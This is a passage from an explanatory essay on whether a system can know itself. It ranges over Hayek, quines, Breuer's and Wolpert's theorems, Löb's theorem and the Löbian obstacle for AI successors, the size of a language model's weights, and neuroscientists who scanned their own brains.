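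Researchers can accept this and still proceed in steps. The words in a dictionary also depend on one another for their meanings, yet lexicographers write one entry at a time and revise earlier entries as they learn more. Some relations also matter more than others. People with prosopagnosia have trouble with faces and little else, so a neuroscientist can learn a good deal about face recognition before explaining other traits, such as musical taste.

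Hayek could answer that she has found only an explanation of the principle. But he also says that, strictly speaking, no explanation is more than that, because each covers only the features that a class of cases share. Gorazda makes this his main objection. He regards a full explanation as an ideal that nobody reaches, in physics or anywhere else, and thinks explanations differ only in how much detail they supply. On this view, the question is whether we can explain brains only in less detail than other things.

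Gorazda thinks we can expect less detail the more the target depends on the workings of our own minds. In his view, we can explain the motion of a solid body very precisely because only our perception of it depends on us, but we can't explain human decisions as precisely. This contrast fits his examples but not waves, which do not depend on our minds at all. Hayek thought we would probably never predict a particular wave. Complexity and lack of access may be enough to explain why decisions are hard to predict. If so, a brain is difficult for us in the same way as the ocean, and studying it with a brain does not add to the difficulty.

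### Meaning and consciousness

Hayek believed that the mind is a physical process, made of the same kinds of event as the rest of nature. But he concluded from the limit he had described that nobody could ever complete the translation from mental to physical terms, so psychologists and economists would always have to speak of beliefs and purposes, not just nerve impulses. He called this a practical dualism. He thought it also affected free will, because even someone who knew that physical processes cause all human action could never recognise a particular decision as the necessary result of particular physical circumstances.

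Lewis finds a tension here. In the late 1940s Hayek had taken up the work of two biologists, Joseph Woodger and Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who held that an organised whole has properties its parts would lack in isolation. This gave him a second reason for refusing to reduce the mind to separate nerve cells. One might have expected him to prefer it, but in his psychology he kept to the argument about complexity. Lewis does not call the two arguments inconsistent, since they have the same conclusion. A larger brain might be able to replace talk of beliefs with talk of nerve cells if the only obstacle is capacity, but if the obstacle is organisation, it would still have to include the relations between the cells, however great its capacity.

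Hayek's friend Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that the book had missed the real difficulty. In *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, Feser quotes letters from 1952 and 1953 in which Popper praises Hayek's account of perception but denies that any causal theory could explain how people use language to describe things and to argue. In an unfinished reply, "Within Systems and About Systems", Hayek claimed that no causal system can describe a system as complex as itself. If the mind were a causal system, we would therefore run into the same obstacles that people take as proof that it isn't one.

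That is a clever answer to anyone who argues that the mind isn't physical because it is hard to explain. If a physical mind would also find itself baffling, our bafflement is no evidence that ours isn't physical. Feser argues that this doesn't answer Popper, who asked how a physical state could be about anything at all. The same question arises about a dog's expectation of a bone, where no mind is examining itself. Feser seems right, and if the puzzle is about reference in general, having to study itself does not make the puzzle any harder for a brain to solve.

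The philosopher Colin McGinn proposes a different limit, on the kinds of idea a brain can form rather than on how much it can store. He thinks we understand things by finding their simple elements and the laws by which these combine, as physicists do with particles and linguists do with words. In his view, nobody can explain conscious experience this way, as a combination of brain parts. He believes that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that our minds cannot form a concept of it.

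This is an example of cognitive closure, which means that some truths are in principle out of reach for minds like ours. Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky argued more generally that every mind has built-in structure that allows it to form some ideas and not others, so there must be truths it cannot grasp. Chomsky called these "mysteries", to distinguish them from problems we merely haven't solved yet.

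Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accuses all three of two confusions, one of which is failing to distinguish a representation from what it represents. He imagines one creature that locates points in space by coordinates, and another that divides space into frames and then smaller frames. Neither can use the other's method, yet both can locate every point as precisely as they like. So a mind that lacks some ways of representing the world does not necessarily miss any part of it.

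The other confusion is to judge what the mind can understand without considering the tools it uses. McGinn compares problems we can't solve to flying, which human beings are not built to do, but Vlerick points out that we fly in aeroplanes. Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but Einstein conceived of them differently with the help of mathematics and earlier scientists' work. Vlerick also doubts McGinn's claim that all our theories combine elements by laws, since statistical sciences such as epidemiology don't seem to fit that pattern.

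McGinn could reply that consciousness calls for a new kind of idea, and that a faster computer won't produce one. Vlerick answers that tools have already changed what kinds of idea people can have, and that nobody can foresee future tools. This is enough for his modest conclusion that closure doesn't follow from having a limited brain. He allows that some truths may still be out of reach. One of his examples somewhat helps McGinn. A colour-blind man can learn to pick out red objects by relying on his wife's judgement, but he still doesn't know what red looks like to her, and McGinn thinks we cannot explain experiences like hers.

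The limit McGinn proposes has little to do with studying one's own kind. If he is right, we can't explain a bat's consciousness either, although its brain is much smaller than ours. A creature with different concepts might be able to explain both the bat's consciousness and ours, even if its brain were no more complex than a human one.

### A description that contains itself

Only one of Hayek's arguments depends on self-reference. If science could explain in detail how our picture of the world represents the world, that picture would have to include a reproduction of itself, because it is part of the world. The reproduction would then have to include a reproduction of itself, and so on forever. Hayek concludes that the idea of completing science is a contradiction in terms.

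If an artist draws her studio with the drawing on the easel, she has to put a smaller drawing in it, and a smaller one in that, until her pencil is too thick to continue. Other kinds of description don't have this problem. An English grammar written in English needs no extra chapter about itself, because its general rules cover its own sentences.

A description can even include every detail of itself, because it can contain instructions for making a copy where the drawing would need a finished one. Here is a complete program, in the programming language Python, that prints its own text:

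```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the text of the whole program under the name *s*, with a gap, marked `%r`, where *s* belongs. (The marks `\n` and `%%` stand for a new line and a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap in *s* with *s*, adds quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines. The program uses *s* twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as text to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a smaller version of itself. Programmers call a program like this a quine, after W. V. O. Quine.

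The American logician Stephen Kleene had proved a more general result in 1938. His recursion theorem implies that one can write a program as though it already had its own text to work with. Suppose that we want a program *p* that, given any input *x*, computes *f*(*p*, *x*), where *f* is anything a computer can calculate from a program's text and an input. The construction has three steps:

1. For any program *t*, let *d*(*t*) be the program "given *x*, run *t* on *t* and *x*".
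2. Write a program *q* that, given *t* and *x*, computes *f*(*d*(*t*), *x*).
3. Let *p* be *d*(*q*).

When *p* is given *x*, it runs *q* on *q* and *x*, which computes *f*(*d*(*q*), *x*). Since *d*(*q*) is *p*, the result is *f*(*p*, *x*). Depending on *f*, the program might count its own instructions, check them for a common type of error, or simulate its own first thousand steps. So a system can contain a full description of its own design without contradiction.

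This is much less than self-understanding. The two-line program copies its text without interpreting it, as a photocopier might copy the plans of a photocopier. The text also describes only the program's design, not its state as it runs. While a program runs, its memory keeps changing, and one part of the memory can't in general hold a complete record of the whole, because the part has fewer possible states. (A theorem by the physicist Thomas Breuer sets a related limit on measurement.) The program could save its state to a disk and inspect it afterwards, but it would then be studying a record of an earlier state.

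A program also cannot use its own text to predict how it will end. If *p* simulates its entire run before giving an answer, the simulated *p* will start a simulation too, and so on without end, so *p* will never answer. Hayek's regress does occur here, though it uses up time as well as space.

The theorem also assumes that somebody has the program's text. A programmer who follows Kleene's construction provides it, but nobody is born with a wiring diagram of their own brain. Neuroscientists would have to obtain one by examining brains, which is difficult.

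### Reading eight billion weights

Language models don't come with a readable description of themselves either, because nothing in ordinary training makes their weights encode one. A model uses its weights to produce every word, but it can't recite them unless someone gives it the numbers to read, just as using nerve cells doesn't let a person count them.

At 16 bits each, the eight billion or so weights of Llama-3.1-8B come to

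8 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits.

Suppose that the model can take in 128,000 tokens at once, an amount of text that engineers call its context. If there are also roughly 128,000 different tokens to choose from, each one carries at most about 17 bits, so a full context holds

128,000 × 17 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁶ bits.

The model would need about 59,000 full contexts to read all its weights, even in the most compact code possible. If it wrote a two-token note about each context's worth of weights, the notes would nearly fill another context. A shorter description of the weights is unlikely to help much. There are far fewer texts of 128,000 tokens than possible sets of weights, so almost none of those sets has an exact description that would fit in one context. Trained weights are more regular than random numbers, but it is very unlikely that anyone could compress them by a factor of 59,000 without losing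 information.

Li and colleagues gave their explainer more information at once by replacing a word with a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each position in the context can then carry 65,536 bits instead of 17. A context full of such lists would hold about 8.4 × 10⁹ bits, still only a fifteenth of the number in the weights, and a model probably couldn't make good use of so many lists at once.

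Hayek put the barrier at the observer's own degree of complexity, but in this example there is no barrier at that point. If the model had to read every weight at once as ordinary text, it could not handle a network with more than about 136,000 weights, far fewer than its own eight billion. If it could read in batches and store notes, it could work through a network larger than itself, given enough time. A person isn't built like a language model at all, yet she would need about 250 years to read the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at one per second without sleeping.

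## What a system cannot measure, predict or prove about itself

A running program can store its own text, but no part of its memory can in general hold a complete record of the whole. Physicists have proved a similar limit for measurement. Other results limit what a system can forecast about its own behaviour and what it can prove about its own reasoning. These results do not make self-knowledge impossible, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. Each rests on assumptions, and an observer can often escape a limit by giving up one of them.

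### One switch among three

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's present states. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

Consider a system of three switches, each on (1) or off (0), in which the first switch is the observer. An observer in this sense needs only a state that can serve as a record. The whole system has eight states, from 000 to 111. The restriction of a state to the observer is the part of it that belongs to the observer:

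*R*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *a*.

| Observer's reading | States of the whole system that give this reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |

An observer inside a system can base its conclusions only on its own present state, because anything it has learned is part of that state. If the observer's state is the same in two different states of the whole system, it will reach the same conclusion in both and cannot tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) calls the reason obvious in the classical case: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the system that contains it.

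The proof assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If someone wired the three switches together so that only 000 and 111 could occur, the first switch would distinguish both possible states. But nobody thinks one part of a brain determines the state of all the others in this way.

Weaker connections still help. Suppose the first switch copies the second. Immediately afterwards, only 000, 001, 110 and 111 are possible, so a reading of 1 shows that the first two switches are on, but not whether the third is on. To draw this conclusion, an observer has to know that the copying took place. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) make the same point about records in general in *The View from Within*. A record does not determine what an observer knows unless the observer also knows which interaction produced it and which starting states were possible.

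Breuer's theorem concerns present states, but records can recover past ones. Suppose the system gains a notebook of three blank switches, and at noon a mechanism copies the original three into it. At one o'clock the notebook still shows which of the eight states the original system was in at noon. It does not show the present state of the enlarged system, which has six switches and 64 possible states. Someone would have to check the original three again to find out whether they had changed since noon.

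Gonda and colleagues studied this difference between past and future in a model where observers are made of the same classical particles as everything else. In one example, the observer's record is the position of its own particle. After an interaction, the observer can learn from this record where another particle was beforehand and what momentum it has now, but not both quantities for the same moment. In the cases they examined, observers faced stricter limits on predicting the future than on working out the past.

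An observer can know its own state completely and still be unable to know other things completely. In this deliberately simple model, an observer whose record was its entire state, but who started with only partial information, could learn at most half of another object's variables. The model allows a narrower range of interactions than real matter does, so we can't infer anything about brains from this fraction.

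An outside observer with three switches of its own can do better than the first switch, because it can copy the original three and distinguish all eight of their states. The two observers then belong to a larger system, and neither can distinguish all of that system's states. This matters for a theory of the whole universe, because the universe has no outside observer. Breuer discusses what his result implies for theories meant to apply to everything.

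An outside observer has a further advantage in quantum physics. The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures a particle and sees a definite result. Wigner, outside, describes the friend and the particle together as a superposition, which combines both possible results rather than containing one that he doesn't know. In principle, he could detect the difference through interference effects. Breuer's *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996) applies the restrictions on measurement from inside to this case and concludes that an apparatus cannot determine whether the joint system it belongs to has interference terms. In Mayburov's model, presented in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* (2002), this is because the quantity that would reveal the interference is incompatible with the reading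 the friend relies on. Mayburov and Breuer disagree about whether such restrictions also explain why the friend sees one result.

### Testing a model of oneself

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that a system cannot gain a complete representation of itself by adding a part that monitors the rest. Kleene's theorem allows a system to contain its own design, but a complete representation would also have to track the monitor's own changing state. A second monitor could track the first, but then a third would be needed to track the second.

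Fields and colleagues conclude that a system's model of itself can at best be heuristic, meaning useful but not guaranteed to be complete, and that the system cannot in general test it. A theorem that the mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 helps to explain why. Moore showed that finitely many observations of a black box cannot determine what is inside it, if the user can press buttons and watch the outputs but cannot open the box. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) uses his theorem to argue that an observer can never identify the source of the information it receives from such a box, because that would require access to the interior.

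A monitor inside a larger system may know the other parts only by the signals they send. Its model of those parts can then fit every signal so far and still be wrong about what produces them. The same problem arises with a box that has one button and a light. If the light has been green on all 1,000 presses so far, the box may contain only a green lamp, or it may contain a counter that turns the light red on press 1,001. Another 1,000 green lights would rule out that counter, but not one set above 2,000.

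The uncertainty disappears if you know that the box has at most 1,000 internal states. After 1,000 presses it must have visited every state it can reach, so if the light has always been green, it always will be. But most real systems have far too many states for this test to be practical. A box with just 300 on-off switches inside could need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ presses.

It is usually better to open the black box, and Moore's theorem gives a surgeon or an engineer no reason not to. A self-model can also be useful without being certain. Someone who believes that she gets irritable when she is hungry can check this against her experience for years, although she will never rule out every other mechanism that would fit.

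### A lamp that defies its forecast

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. Takács traces the later debate about self-prediction to Popper's articles and reports that Popper derived the impossibility from Gödel's work. Part of the difficulty is that a machine needs an up-to-date description of its own state to predict itself, and taking in that description changes the state.

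Hansen and Wolf (2018) explain in *The Measurement Problem Is the “Measurement” Problem* that Popper also thought classical physics provides no way to extract information from a system without disturbing it in untraceable ways. This claim is more doubtful. Svozil (2016) notes in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that one can in principle make a classical disturbance as small as one likes. For example, a very light pendulum used to measure a very heavy one hardly disturbs it. In quantum physics the disturbance has a minimum, because any measurement exchanges at least one quantum.

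Even if measurements never disturbed a system, the system could still make a forecast wrong by reacting to it. Suppose a screen shows a forecast of whether a lamp will be on or off at noon. Just before noon, the lamp's controller reads the forecast and switches the lamp to the opposite state, so either forecast would be wrong.

| Forecast on the screen | Lamp at noon | Forecast correct? |
|---|---|---|
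| On | Off | No |
| Off | On | No |

If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, the lamp's state *L* depends on the forecast *F* by the rule

*L* = 1 − *F*.

A correct forecast requires *L* = *F*, which gives *F* = ½, and the screen cannot show ½. A more powerful computer behind the screen would make no difference.

Yet a child in the next room who knows what the screen will show can easily predict the lamp by writing down the opposite. Her forecast is right because the controller responds to the screen and not to what she wrote. If the controller responded to her forecast instead, it would be wrong, like the one on the screen.

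The child doesn't need to isolate her forecast perfectly, because faint effects of her writing won't spoil it unless they change what the lamp does. Perfect isolation is probably impossible anyway. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael points out that when a computer displays its answer, the effects spread. A camera may record the screen, or someone in the room may read it and tell other people.

Takács concludes from the paradox of self-prediction that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That follows only if determinism requires that some predictor inside the world could forecast everything, including its own behaviour. In the weaker and more common sense, determinism means that earlier events and the laws of nature fix what happens later. The lamp and its controller are deterministic in this sense.

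### Wolpert's demons

David Wolpert turned this kind of reversal into a theorem about any device that observes, predicts or remembers, first in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and then, more simply, in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). Let *u* be a complete history of the universe, including the device. An inference device has two features that depend on *u*:

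- *X*(*u*) is how the device is set up, which includes the question it has to answer.
- *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

The device infers a quantity, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon, if for each possible value some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history where the device has that set-up.

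Now let the quantity be the device's own answer, and ask whether that answer is no. To be correct, the device must say yes exactly when it says no, so that

*Y* = −*Y*,

and neither 1 nor −1 satisfies this equation. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one thing. The proof is short, but the definition is generous, since Wolpert gives a device credit even when it is right by accident. He also sets no limit on computing power and needs neither chaos nor quantum uncertainty, only that the device belongs to the universe it answers questions about.

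The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now usually called a demon, that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore see the whole future. Wolpert says Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. The same limit applies to a device inside the universe that answers after the event, even if someone gives it the correct value before it answers, because it can't correctly answer some questions about its own answer. Similarly, a person who had to say "yes" or "no" to "Will you say no?" would be wrong either way. An intellect outside the universe would not have this problem.

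In a second theorem, Wolpert proves that two devices can never each infer the other, provided that each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. For example, if Bob is asked whether Alice is answering yes while Alice is asked whether Bob is *not* answering yes, they cannot both be right, because Bob's answer would have to match Alice's and hers would have to be the opposite of his. So two scientists with identical brains cannot both have guaranteed knowledge of each other's current conclusions. They can take turns, though. If Alice writes down her answer and Bob reads it before giving his, he can be right about her, and they can swap roles later.

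These theorems exclude less than they may seem to. Wolpert shows that if one device can infer another, and the two are independent and reach different conclusions, the second must fail to infer at least three yes-or-no quantities. A system of ten switches has 1,024 states and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ such quantities, one for each way of dividing the states into two groups. Real devices fail to infer far more than three, but mostly for ordinary reasons such as missing data.

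In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) similarly reverses yes and no to show that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Hansen and Wolf are sceptical of contradictions that come from self-measurement, because deriving them requires treating the experience of having observed something as a symbol in a formal theory. Their objection is somewhat persuasive if the question is what a conscious observer could notice, but less so against Wolpert, whose devices need only give an answer.

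### Forecasts about people

The British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay applied this reasoning to human choices. Suppose a scientist monitors Anna's brain and, without telling her, correctly forecasts that she will order tea. If she heard the forecast and believed it, her brain would be in a different state from the one the forecast describes, and she might order coffee. MacKay called this logical indeterminacy, meaning that Anna would not necessarily be right to believe the forecast, even though the scientist is.

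Anna's case is less extreme than that of the neurologist who wore Conee's device, for whom forming any belief about the relevant brain state made that belief false. The scientist may be able to find a forecast that allows for Anna's reaction. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that no prediction about a person can account for how learning it affects them. He cites control theory, the study of systems that adjust to their own results, as a refutation.

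Suppose that a road authority publishes a forecast of *f* cars on a bridge, and that drivers respond so that the actual number is

1,200 − *f*/2.

A forecast of 1,000 cars brings 700, a forecast of 600 brings 900, and a forecast of 800 brings exactly 800. As long as the response changes smoothly with the forecast and stays within the range of possible forecasts, at least one forecast will come true when published. The lamp has no such forecast because it can only be on or off.

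Suppose the scientist finds a forecast that will be true if Anna believes it but false if she doesn't. MacKay's answer was that Anna would make no mistake by rejecting it, so she still doesn't have to accept it. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that her choice escapes physical causes, because those causes may also settle whether she believes the forecast. The argument also applies only when her belief affects whether the forecast comes true. A doctor can tell Anna that her heart will beat at least a thousand times in the next hour, and she would be right to believe it.

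### Why a reasoner cannot endorse all its proofs

*Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) points out that the same pattern occurs in logic and computing. Gödel constructed a statement that is provable if and only if it isn't, and Turing constructed a program that halts if and only if it doesn't. Each contradiction shows that something we assumed, such as a complete list of correct answers, cannot exist. The results that matter most for self-trust concern what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

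Let *T* be a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Because proofs in *T* can be numbered, some of its statements about numbers amount to statements about its proofs. Two theorems limit what *T* can prove about its own proofs.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if *T* is consistent, which means that it never proves a contradiction, then *T* cannot prove that it is consistent.

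Löb's theorem: if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*.

The second is surprising because the statement in quotation marks means only that *P* is true if *T* proves it. Löb's theorem implies that *T* can prove this statement only when it can also prove *P*. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential statement *S* that is equivalent in *T* to "If *T* proves *S*, then *P*."

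1. Suppose that *T* proves *S*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", because that is what *S* says. It also proves "*T* proves *S*", because it can check its own proofs. So it proves *P*.
2. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Together with step 2, this gives "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
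4. But that is *S*, so *T* has proved *S*, and it can also prove that it has.
5. From steps 3 and 4, *T* proves *P*.

A reasoner that works in *T* might want to endorse all its proofs in advance by proving, for every *P*, that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. But if *T* proved this when *P* is "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem *T* would also prove that 0 = 1, making the reasoner inconsistent. Gödel's theorem follows because "*T* is consistent" amounts to saying that if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, so if *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

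*T*'s inability to prove its own consistency matters less than it may seem, because an inconsistent system of this kind proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Someone who doubted *T*'s consistency would learn nothing from finding a proof of it in *T*, since *T* would also contain that proof if it were inconsistent. Searching for the proof would be a no-lose investigation of the sort Titelbaum describes.

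The reasoner can still prove particular statements and rely on them one by one. An outsider with stronger assumptions can also prove that *T* is consistent, as the German mathematician Gerhard Gentzen did for ordinary arithmetic in 1936. His proof used a principle that cannot be proved in arithmetic, so anyone who also doubts that principle will want another proof. Like the second observer with three switches, he used a larger system to answer a question about a smaller one.

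### Successors that reason in the same way

The limit on endorsement affects an agent that requires proof before it acts. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in *T*. The agent cannot know every action the successor will take, because if it could, it would have little need for a successor. But it knows that the successor will act only when *T* proves the action safe.

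To approve the design, the agent must infer "this action is safe" from "*T* proves that this action is safe", for actions nobody has thought of yet. Löb's theorem prevents it from justifying that inference in *T*. The agent therefore can't give this general argument for a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does, even if both reason perfectly.

An agent could build a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the principle that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same principle about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₅ can approve one that uses *T*₄, which can approve one that uses *T*₃. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the sequence runs out after five generations. The same problem affects an agent that only wants to approve its own future decisions.

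The obstacle arises only if an agent demands proof. People train apprentices and trust their own future judgement because of past results, and they accept some risk of being wrong. An agent that demanded a proof of its own soundness would resemble the inquirer in the strong reading of Alston's circle, who may draw no conclusion until she has justified her faculties. An agent that relaxes the demand still needs a principled way to decide how much to trust a reasoner like itself.

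One partial answer uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to print 1, then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. Either a firm yes or a firm no would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases. If it says yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly ½, so neither answer is false. In effect the oracle uses the value *F* = ½ that the lamp's screen could not show. Reflective oracles can be used to describe agents that reason about each other without contradiction, but no ordinary computer can implement one exactly, and they don't supply the missing proof of soundness.

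Logical induction, an algorithm from 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as proofs arrive. It is designed so that no betting strategy a computer could carry out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the algorithm learns to trust its own later judgements. For the statement "the algorithm currently gives this statement a probability below 50%", its probability settles towards 50%, where a bettor can't exploit it. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Still, it suggests that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in its own reasoning without a proof that the reasoning is sound.

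### Knowledge without a guarantee

Repeated readings by the single switch can also reveal more than the theorem about present states might suggest, if someone can set up the system in the same way many times. The switch can copy the second switch in one run and the third in another, or register whether the two agree, while a counter outside the system keeps the totals. Each reading gives only part of the answer, but if the second switch is on in 30% of cases, the recorded share after 1,000 independent readings of it will usually be within 3 percentage points of that figure.

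Predictions about oneself can be reliable in the same way. Suppose Anna's diary for the past year shows that she ordered coffee on 90% of days. She starts forecasting "coffee" every morning, and on one day in 20, chosen by nothing more than mood, seeing the forecast makes her order the opposite of what she would otherwise have had. Her forecast is then right with a probability of

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

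If she did the opposite every day, like the lamp, she would be right only 10% of the time. Between these extremes, her accuracy depends on how strongly she reacts to her own forecasts, which she can find out by keeping the diary for another year. A friend who makes the same forecast on days when Anna makes none, and doesn't tell her, will be right 90% of the time.

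## What people can find out about their own brains and minds

Anna's diary could improve her forecasts because it recorded what she had actually done. A neuroscientist might want to keep a similar diary of her brain, made of scans. We study everything else by perceiving and measuring it, but we also know our own minds by introspection (attending to our own thoughts and experiences). Battaglia and colleagues see a peculiar obstacle here, because they think these two kinds of evidence cannot support each other.

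### The boundary around a brain

Battaglia and colleagues compare consciousness to height. Someone who thinks you are tall can check by measuring you, and can measure herself the same way. They treat another person's consciousness as a similar hypothesis, supported by evidence such as brain scans. But they say a scientist can't collect this evidence about her own consciousness, because "I cannot measure my own brain in a transparent (or opaque) way."

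The reason they give is that a brain's internal activity lies behind a Markov blanket. In statistics, this is a boundary that carries all the influence between the inside of a system and the outside. Once you know the state of the boundary, learning more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside:

P(inside, outside | boundary) = P(inside | boundary) × P(outside | boundary).

For a brain, the boundary would consist mainly of signals from the senses and to the muscles. In the paper's two examples, a surgeon could not operate on her own motor cortex, because she would lose the ability to move the scalpel, and nobody can hear the cells of their own auditory cortex firing.

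The equation doesn't support the conclusion, because it implies that information has to pass through the boundary, not that it can't. Battaglia and colleagues also accept that other people can measure your brain, even though it has a boundary too. A scanner carries information from a volunteer's head to a screen, and the information enters the scientist's brain through her eyes. If the scientist is her own volunteer, the information can take the same route.

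The illustrations show only that some procedures interfere with the part of the brain that the person needs to carry them out. A surgeon can avoid this by letting a colleague operate. The other case doesn't need a colleague, since an electrode in someone's auditory cortex could drive a loudspeaker. She would hear her own cells firing, although the sound would make them fire more.

Battaglia and colleagues also cite a theorem by Fields and colleagues that a system cannot in general test its own model of itself. That theorem concerns a monitor inside the system, but a scanner isn't part of the brain it scans.

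### Two versions of one hypothesis

The rest of the paper depends less on the boundary. Many philosophers hold the opposite of what Battaglia and colleagues say about evidence. They think each of us can tell that we ourselves are conscious, but that no evidence could rule out the possibility that nobody else is. Battaglia and colleagues try to reconcile the two positions with an idea from the philosopher David Papineau. Papineau holds that an experience and the brain state underlying it are the same thing, but that people have two kinds of concept for it, one from having the experience and the other from observing brains and behaviour.

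"I am conscious" therefore has an introspective version and a physical version. According to the paper, introspection can support only the introspective version, and perception only the physical one. The paper presents this as a paradox, because evidence for a hypothesis should support it however it is worded. It suggests that this may be why consciousness seems impossible to explain in physical terms.

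But evidence about something under one description often doesn't carry over to another description until somebody discovers that both refer to the same thing. An astronomer who sees through a telescope that the evening star has phases, like the moon, has no reason to expect them in the morning star until she learns that both are Venus. Similarly, if a scientist finds that volunteers who report a flash of light regularly show a burst of activity in the visual cortex, then seeing a flash herself gives her some evidence that her own visual cortex has just been active. Battaglia and colleagues describe a research programme of this kind, Francisco Varela's neurophenomenology, which uses people's descriptions of their experience to interpret recordings of their brains, and the recordings to refine the descriptions.

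This answers the paradox for particular experiences. It doesn't prove that other people are conscious at all, because anyone who matches reports with scans already assumes that the reports express experiences. Doubt about whether other people are conscious is much older than brain scanning and has little to do with whether a scientist can scan herself.

The paper proposes experiments such as disturbing the brain with magnetic pulses while a person introspects, and simulating systems that observe themselves to various depths. Simulations would have a clear advantage, because the programmer could compare the system's conclusions about itself with its actual state.

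### Scientists in their own scanners

For 532 days, from September 2012 to March 2014, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack was the only subject of his own study. Poldrack, Laumann and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term neural and physiological phenotyping of a single human*, report 104 scanning sessions and 48 blood samples. They mainly measured resting functional connectivity, or how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies at rest.

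Most of Poldrack's brain networks were largely stable over the 18 months. The networks for vision, movement and attention varied most between sessions, although earlier comparisons had found that sensory and motor regions vary least from person to person. Scanning a hundred volunteers once each could not have shown this variation within one person. On Tuesdays he had no food or caffeine before his scan because a blood test followed it, and on Thursdays he had both. Connectivity within several networks was higher on Tuesdays, but the study can't separate the effects of food and caffeine.

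It also showed that a small group of fibres in Poldrack's corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, runs roughly from front to back. Fibres there normally run from side to side. He could never have found this difference by introspection.

His expectations might have influenced the results. To reduce this risk, he looked at individual scans only to check their quality, and saw no analysis of changes over time for about the first six months. Before analysing the data, the team also predicted in writing that the severity of his psoriasis and his mood would each be associated with the activity of immune genes in his blood. The prediction about psoriasis was right, but to the team's surprise, they found no significant association for mood.

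Poldrack and colleagues admit that they can't completely rule out the possibility that expectations influenced the results, but they say it is hard to see how a person's expectations could produce relations between their gene activity and complicated statistics about their brain. They also published the data and programs, so anyone who distrusts Poldrack's reading of his own brain can repeat most of the analysis in under five hours.

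Nico Dosenbach, a neurologist in St. Louis, changed his own brain to study it. Some of his young patients wear a cast on their stronger arm to make them use the weaker one, and he wanted to know what this does to the brain. Washington University in St. Louis' *Previously undetected brain pulses may help circuits survive disuse, injury* (2020) reports that he wore a pink cast on his healthy right arm for two weeks in 2015. He lay in a brain scanner for 30 minutes every morning during those two weeks and the two weeks before and after.

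Dosenbach noticed almost immediately that his right arm was getting worse and his left hand stronger. His right-hand grip fell from 124 pounds of force to 90. The scans showed that within 48 hours, activity in the brain regions controlling the arm had begun to lose its synchrony with the rest of the movement system. According to the study, whose first author was Dillan Newbold, this continued for as long as the cast stayed on and reversed afterwards. Newbold also found large, spontaneous pulses of activity in the unused regions, which may help preserve them.

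The team then repeated the experiment on two other scientists and found much the same. In *Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen*, a further analysis of the same three people, Chauvin, Newbold and colleagues (2025) report that Dosenbach lost 27% of his grip strength, while the others lost 42% and 39%. He also had the fewest pulses, but the researchers can't say whether this was because of his brain or because his scans took images only half as often.

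All three subjects knew they were wearing a cast, but it is hard to believe that their expectations produced the pulses. The pulses occurred mostly on the side of the brain that controls the cast arm, were absent before the cast went on and disappeared after it came off. No one had seen such pulses before, so the subjects were unlikely to expect them.

People can measure their own brains. When Poldrack looked at a graph of his visual network, he used that same network to see it, but the graph showed the network's past activity. The claim that a brain cannot measure itself is more plausible if it covers only the brain's activity while it is doing the measuring.

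### Watching one's own brain live

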